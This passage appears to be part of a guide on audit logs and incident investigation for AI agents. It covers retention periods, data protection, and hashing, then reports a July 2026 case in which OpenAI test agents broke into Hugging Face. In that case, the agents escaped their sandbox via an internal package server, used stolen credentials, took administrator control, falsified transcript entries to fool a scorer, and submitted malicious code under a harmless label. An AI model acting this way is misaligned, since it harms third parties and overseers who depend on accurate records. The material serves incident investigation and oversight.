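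Under a zero-retention contract, the model provider doesn't keep prompts and replies after answering. The first row would read "never stored", and the company's own copy would be the only one from the start. Such a contract protects customers' privacy, but a company that signs one should keep its own text for longer than 30 days.

A log that keeps records for 90 days can still help explain a problem that began 100 days ago. If the agent had made the same mistake every day, the log would contain about nine-tenths of the cases. It would lack the earliest ones, which are the most useful for finding the change that caused the problem.

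To preserve a run, a company needs

```
retention period > time to notice the problem + time to stop deletion
```

The second term is often longer than companies expect. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of LevelBlue, which responds to such incidents, describes clients who took three days to discover that they couldn't find a log or had never stored it. LevelBlue benefits if companies worry about this, but a company can easily check the claim by asking its staff to produce the log of a run from 80 days ago.

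When a log expires, the company should record the deletion. Microsoft's specification has an event type for the removal of old audit data, but it does not require the event to state which entries the toolkit removed. The event also goes into the 100,000-event history, where later events can overwrite it.

### Full records and data protection law

An investigator would want the customer's file, both drafts and the identity of everyone involved, all of which is personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask a company to erase their data, but the company may keep what it needs to meet a legal duty or handle a legal claim. The AI Act leaves these rules in force. According to White & Case, the EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR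 when the Omnibus took effect.

The operator of a high-risk system will be able to cite the six-month minimum, but Article 19 makes an exception where data protection law provides otherwise, and it is unclear how far that exception goes.

If the mail company's agent isn't high-risk, the company can't rely on the six-month rule and needs another reason to keep the data, such as defending itself against a complaint. That reason justifies keeping the text of the disputed email, but it is a weak basis for keeping copies of thousands of customer files from runs nobody has questioned.

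### Redaction, encryption and access

Companies can reduce the personal data in a log in several ways, and each takes something away from an investigator:

| Method | What it protects | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Redact a field | The value never enters the log | Nobody can check a rule that depends on that value |
| Encrypt the text | A stolen copy is unreadable without the key | Slower searches, and a lost key means lost evidence |
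| Separate access rights | Most staff see only times, rules and decisions | Delay while someone approves access |
| Delete the text and keep its hash | The text is gone | The hash can confirm a copy but can't recreate one |

Redaction does less damage if the replacement is informative. A label such as "[account number]" lets an auditor see why mail-04 matched, and using the same code each time a number appears also lets the auditor see whether both drafts contained it. The redaction program can replace only data it recognizes, so a number spelled out in words, which the rule also missed, would stay in the log.

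Encryption also makes deletion easier. If the company encrypts each customer's text with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make every copy unreadable, including the backups. It must not do this while that customer has an open complaint.

Keeping only a hash works better for the email than for the refused draft. The customer can produce the email for comparison, though the hashes will differ if mail software has changed even a line break. Once the company deletes the refused draft, nobody has a copy to compare, so its hash is almost useless as evidence of what the agent first tried to disclose.

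### Guessing the text behind a hash

A hash hides long, unpredictable text well, but it is poor protection for personal data that someone can guess. If the eight characters of the account number in the example are all digits, there are 100 million possibilities, and a program that tries a million hashes a second will find the right one within 100 seconds. The same attack works on the hash of a whole email if the attacker knows everything in it except the number.

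One defense is to add a long random value before calculating the hash:

```
stored hash = SHA-256( random value + text )
```

The company keeps the random value with the text, outside the log. Once it deletes both, nobody can test guesses at the text against the hash, but nobody can use the hash to confirm the customer's copy either. The company should therefore keep the email's random value until the period for complaints has passed.

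Sharif's March draft hashes tool arguments without adding a random value, so when a database query's only argument is a customer number, that number is easy to guess from the hash. Sharif recognizes part of the problem and tells companies to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form" and to respond to erasure requests within 30 days.

To erase a record without breaking the chain, the draft replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time and hash, and the reason for the deletion. Someone who can predict the record's other fields could still test guesses at the deleted personal data against the hash, so Sharif's claim that this method removes all personal data from the record goes too far. Removing the hash from the tombstone would not help, since the next entry in the chain also contains it.

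Tombstones also destroy more evidence than necessary. A tombstone for event 4 would remove the record of the refusal along with the text. Its outcome field would read "success", because the draft sets that value for every tombstone. "Success" refers to the deletion, but a program that counts refusals by outcome would miss this one.

A better design would keep the text and its random value in a separate store from the start, with only the protected hash in the log. The company could then delete the text without changing the chain, and event 4 would still show a refusal under mail-04.

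### The cost of keeping records

Many companies discard most of their logs to save money. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports on a 2026 Dynatrace survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organizations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs. Two-thirds of respondents said the cost of their log management had outgrown its value. Large enterprises spend an average of nearly $2.5 million a year on logging tools.

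Dynatrace sells monitoring and log management software, so it profits if companies conclude that their current tools are expensive and leave gaps. The 86% also applies only to the half that discard logs, and it covers logs of every kind, much of which may be repetitive server messages that no investigator would miss. The survey doesn't show that companies discard 86% of their agents' approvals and refusals.

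Those records are cheap to store. If the mail company has 1,000 runs a day like the example, eight one-kilobyte entries per run add up to 8 megabytes a day, or about 2.9 gigabytes a year. Even at an assumed price of $10 per gigabyte, a year of entries would cost about $29. If the full text takes another 100 kilobytes per run, it would add 36.5 gigabytes and $365 a year.

Logging every model input in full can make long runs take up far more storage than necessary, because a harness usually resends the whole conversation at every step. In a run of 200 steps that each add 5 kilobytes, the inputs total about 100 megabytes but contain only 1 megabyte of unique text. The harness should store each piece of text once and list the pieces that went into each input, which preserves the same information at about a hundredth of the size.

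The staff time spent handling requests for access and erasure will probably cost more than storage, which is another reason to keep less text.

### A tiered scheme for the example run

The objection that audit logging is too expensive or invasive is strongest against a plan to keep everything for everyone to read. The mail company could instead divide the record of a run like this:

| Part of the record | Who can read it | Kept for |
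|---|---|---|
| All eight entries without text, and the run summary | Auditors and security staff | 12 months |
| The user's request and both drafts, encrypted | An investigator, with a second person's consent | 6 months |
| The customer data the agent read, the model's full inputs and its reasoning, encrypted | The same | 30 days, or 6 months if a rule refused an action |

The 12 months match the period that Sharif recommends for high-risk systems. The other periods are a judgment for this company. The system should also log each time someone opens the encrypted text. A complaint should immediately stop the deletion of all records of the run.

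After 100 days, the whole example run would still be available because the refusal in event 4 extended the shortest retention period. A hold would be a bad trigger for this extension because mail-02 holds every email to a customer, so the company would keep every file for six months.

If the agent had spelled out the account number on its first attempt, rule mail-04 would not have matched and the customer data would be gone after 30 days. An investigator could still read the email and identify the approver, but might not find out where the agent got the number. That loss is acceptable for a mail agent, because the complaint is mainly about what the email disclosed, but not for an agent that decides on loans, where the applicant's data may be the only way to tell whether the decision was fair.

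The scheme is still somewhat invasive for employees, because it records every approval by staff-042 for a year. Sharif suggests recording a pseudonym or a role instead of a name. The pseudonym is better, because an entry with only "team leader" can't show whether someone approved their own request. The company should also promise not to use these records to measure how fast people work. The AI Act lets EU countries and collective agreements give workers more protection when employers use AI, so the company may face stricter limits in some places.

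## Using the records to investigate an incident

The mail company has records of most of the run, and a customer wants an explanation. An investigator now has to use those records to write an account that someone outside the company could check.

### From the complaint to the findings

The investigator should secure evidence in the order in which it will disappear, starting with the harness's ring buffer, then the temporary machine on which the agent ran, the model provider's copy of the prompts, and finally the logs with longer retention periods. The investigator should also stop scheduled deletion, work on copies and give the hash of each original to an outside party, so that nobody can later blame the investigation for altering the originals.

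The period under study should begin before the first sign of trouble. The complaint points to event 7, but the rule engine rejected the first draft almost three minutes earlier, and someone could have changed the mail rules weeks before that. A sensible starting point is the last change to the model, harness, prompt or policy.

The company's records and the mail provider's also have to share one clock. Suppose the provider's log shows message 77f0c2 arriving at 14:05:58.400, four seconds before the harness sent it. The harness sent the request at 14:06:02.417 and wrote its entry, including the provider's reply, at 14:06:02.981. The message must have arrived between those two times, so the provider's clock is slow by

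```
at least   14:06:02.417 − 14:05:58.400 = 4.017 seconds
at most    14:06:02.981 − 14:05:58.400 = 4.581 seconds
```

The provider's other times from that afternoon need the same correction. Clocks drift, so an investigation covering several days needs one shared event near the start and another near the end.

The message number links the harness's entry to the provider's, and the run number links the entries inside the company. Two entries that match only in time may belong to different emails, so the link between them is a guess until other evidence confirms it.

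The linked entries form a timeline. Each line should name its source record and show the original time beside the corrected one. Where two records disagree, the timeline should show both versions. The investigator can then check the agent's own report against the timeline. If the agent reported removing the account number, the text of draft 2 shows whether it did.

Next come the rival explanations. Suppose draft 2 spells the account number out in words:

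| Explanation | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The agent disguised the number to get past rule mail-04 | The reply it received at event 4, and its reasoning before event 5 |
| A note in the customer's file asked for numbers in words | The text that the query in event 3 returned |
| The prompt told the agent to write numbers out | Prompt version 31, and other emails written under it |

The first draft is evidence against the second and third explanations. The agent had the same file and prompt when it wrote that draft, yet it used digits and changed them only after the refusal.

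Finally, the investigator should mark each finding as observed, inferred or unknown. The mail provider's receipt of draft 2 is observed, because the provider's log shows it. The claim that the agent meant to evade the rule is an inference, and the report should state the assumptions behind it. The records are consistent with staff-042 either knowing or not knowing of the refusal, so the answer is unknown.

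*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), offers a framework that divides causes into system-related factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as hidden instructions in a file) and cognitive factors (such as a misunderstood request). To tell them apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. A note in the customer's file would be a contextual factor, and the activity log might be enough to find it. A system-related cause is harder to establish because the model's developer usually holds the evidence.

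### Who held the records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began to communicate through Artifactory, an internal server for software packages. They used flaws in that server to reach the internet, found exposed credentials there, and got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

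No single organization had the whole record:

| Holder | Records |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts with the models' reasoning, the agents' message board in Artifactory, security alerts |
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own servers |
| A hacked sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider | Logs of the commands the agents ran from there |
| An account at an unnamed storage service ("Organization 1") | Credentials, payloads and replies that the agents had stored |
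| Two public repositories on Hugging Face | Tools, command output and copied files |
| A link-shortening service | Pieces of the agents' scripts |

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same attack without knowing it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account in its own investigation. These shared identifiers connected the two investigations, as the message number connects the records in the mail example.

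The parties also studied different periods. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on July 9, the outside investigators' period on June 26, and OpenAI's table of events on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory. A study of July 9 to 13 could explain how the agents got in, but it would leave out the weeks of training when, according to OpenAI, models learned to use improvised channels.

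### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not yet know which model was behind them. On July 27 it published a detailed timeline, which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

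Much of this evidence came from some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face's staff retrieved from the hacked sandbox at Modal while stopping the attack. They matched the entries to shell commands and submitted benchmark answers, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs. An AI model helped them decipher most of the payloads, which the agents had cut into pieces and encrypted. Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would have had a much poorer record of the agents' preparations.

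Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident, which is good advice for any company whose agents might do something that looks like an attack.

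The agents took at least 17,600 actions, a total that includes only those Hugging Face could recover. The total is a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agents made every destructive call to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

A post-mortem from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes noisy logs. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, agents repeated actions that had already succeeded and filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. They also left encryption keys behind, which made the attack easier to decode. The Alliance recommends discarding malformed commands as routine noise. That makes sense when reading the log during an attack, but the company should still store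 them, because a failed command can show what the agent was trying to do.

Two outside groups also found material that the agents had left in public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an analysis by the security firm HiddenLayer, covers 544 objects from two repositories that the firm's monitoring had spotted during the attack. The firm retrieved 510 of them. Their upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the period that Hugging Face reconstructed. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the other group followed chains of shortened links in September and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own evidence but had not known about the list of links, which had been public for over two months.

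### What the outside investigators read

OpenAI also let in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work.

Their first main source was a copy of the message board. That part of Artifactory held about 20 million files and directories, 1.2 million of which had the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files. Reassembled, they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had sent these by July 13, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

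The second source was the transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample overrepresents attackers, so it can't show what share of the agents on the board joined in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had been in contact with the board, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 180 of these were also in the first set, so there were roughly 1,300 transcripts in all.

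The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The investigators estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. For two visits, they also mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a phase of a project on the board. A separate field for the agent's identity would have prevented that mistake.

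To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contain only a little over 90% of that activity because they have gaps. The test is good because the board and the transcripts are separate records, but 100 messages is a small sample. Even if the investigators had traced every message in it, the sample alone could not rule out that up to about 3% of the board's messages came from agents outside the set.

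Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They would know if each agent's log had ended with a marker recording the reason it stopped.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read and analyze most of this material, and spot-checked the results where they could. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

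These analysis agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not clearly identify this as deception. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was also one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have noticed them. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, at least on the most important findings.

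### False entries in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%, which they report as "roughly 7%". OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and these transcripts came mainly from those that had used the message board. The 7% given in press accounts of the incident is therefore not an estimate for OpenAI's agents in general.

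Seven percent of the agents made the record of some tool calls differ from what had actually run, but they did not invent their whole transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were still visible in the transcripts. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one known case and subtler falsification would be harder to find. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and earlier counts with looser criteria gave about 50%.

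The agents' tampering was meant to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. They assumed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. The investigators found no case in which an agent explained the tampering as a way to mislead people.

OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, the investigators found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which they describe as the real ones. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different copy, or if OpenAI was referring to another set of runs. Neither report settles this, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could resolve the question by listing which program writes each copy of the log and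 who reads it.

The message board is less reliable evidence than its size suggests. Agents had administrator rights on the system that ran it by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. However, they had no transcripts of the agents that gained administrator rights, so they can't rule out later changes.

### Solutions or scorer

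The reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the timeline Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concluded the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

The files that the agents took don't show which of these explanations is correct. The only customer content they accessed on Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. Such datasets could contain both solutions and clues about scoring.

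The order of events is more helpful. Within hours of setting up the message board on July 8, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success. They didn't trust this method because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code. Many were also convinced that their tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's figures suggest that they had good reason. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Information about the scorer was more useful to agents that had no hope of a genuine solution.

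The investigators' explanation fits this evidence better, and they had reasoning text and messages that Hugging Face had never seen. It is still an inference, partly because AI agents selected and summarized much of that text. With the three marks from the mail example, some of the main findings would look like this:

| Finding | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers | Observed | Both companies' records show it |
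| They wanted to understand the scorer more than to steal solutions | Inferred | The order of events, messages and reasoning text |
| Nobody altered the message board before OpenAI copied it | Inferred, with less confidence | No successful deletion in the transcripts, but agents had the necessary rights by July 19 |
| Why many agents stopped early on July 12 | Unknown | The transcripts give no reason |
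| Whether false entries reached OpenAI's monitors | Unknown | The two reports are hard to reconcile |

### How independent the investigation was

The investigators call their work independent, but a critic could object to several of its terms. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and selected the data. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not query the internal research model that had driven the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and commented on its emphasis and tone.

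The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The agreement left out:

- how the behavior arose in training
- whether it was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents attacked anyone else through the same board
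- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs worked
- the extent of the security breach, including the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13

Wijk and colleagues disclose most of this. They took no payment but received free computing credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes. One limit it notes is on quotations from the models' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had over 100, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced their judgment. They stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data than it had first planned.

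The investigators' findings on what the agents did between July 7 and 13 deserve considerable trust. They tested their data for gaps, reported their own mistakes and published a result about false entries that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. But they were investigating the agents, and OpenAI's conduct was largely off limits. For example, none of the seven questions covers the June 27 decision to let an evaluation continue, even though it falls within the period.

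By the standards of the 2025 framework, the investigators received good activity logs but little access to the system. OpenAI removed some of the context about how the research model was trained and used, and the investigators couldn't run the model again. They could describe contextual causes, such as impossible tasks and messages from other agents, much better than causes in training. The public depends on OpenAI for information about the training causes. OpenAI reports that its own review found more cheating and more probing of the environment as training went on.

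The next investigation would be stronger if the company could not decide alone which period and data it covers. An outside party could hold a list of all runs and their hashes, so that investigators could draw their own sample and notice if a run were missing. The company could still protect trade secrets in the published version.

### Finding the decisive step in a long trace

Even with a complete trace, someone has to find the step where the run went wrong. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for identifying the exact step. With accuracy that low, an investigator can treat a model's answer as, at most, a suggestion about where to start reading.

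Models have since become much more useful for this work. In July 2026, an open-weight model helped Hugging Face reconstruct thousands of actions within hours, and OpenAI's outside investigators could not have covered their material in six days without AI. Neither case produced an accuracy figure to compare with 14.2%, because nobody had a list of correct answers. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes their analysis agents made, but finding that time is difficult.

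Better records may help an investigation as much as better models. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, fuller records made it possible to identify the exact step at fault far more often than standard traces did, but the test covered only faults that they had injected themselves.

LEDGER, from 2026, links claims about a run to the events that support them. With these links, a person checking a thousand pages of machine-written analysis could open the cited events instead of searching millions of tokens. An invented difference between two datasets, for instance, should have no event behind it. The links can't reveal evidence that the analysis left out, and a genuine event may not support the claim attached to it. It therefore makes sense to check every link behind the main conclusions, then ask a second model to search for events that contradict them.

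### Recording, reading and reporting

OpenAI had records of the trouble two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face:

| Date | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym evaluation that is using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory. They take it offline and preserve its storage |
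| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 11 | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face server |
| July 19 | Another alert starts a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its findings with the Hugging Face attack and informs the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The delay came mainly from how people interpreted the records, rather than from the recording itself. OpenAI says the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Once OpenAI had made the connection, reporting was fairly quick.

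OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the June alert shows that a warning can reach staff without stopping anything. Its new rules for responders are more convincing. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the people paged about a severe alert can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

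The gap was longer in the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on June 18, and the government received a report of it 84 days later, on September 10. Three explanations fit these dates. If no log captured the access when it happened, the fix is better recording. If an entry existed but nobody read or understood it, more logging would only have given staff more to overlook. If someone understood it early but waited to tell the government, the failure was in reporting, which no log format can fix.

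To tell these apart, an investigator needs the time of the first entry about the access and the time when someone first recognized what it meant. An ordinary audit log can supply the first time, but the second requires a record of the alerts, including who opened each one, when, and what they decided. A delay of 84 days also lets evidence expire. Under the mail company's original retention periods, the full text would have been gone for almost two months by then, and the harness's log would have been six days from deletion.
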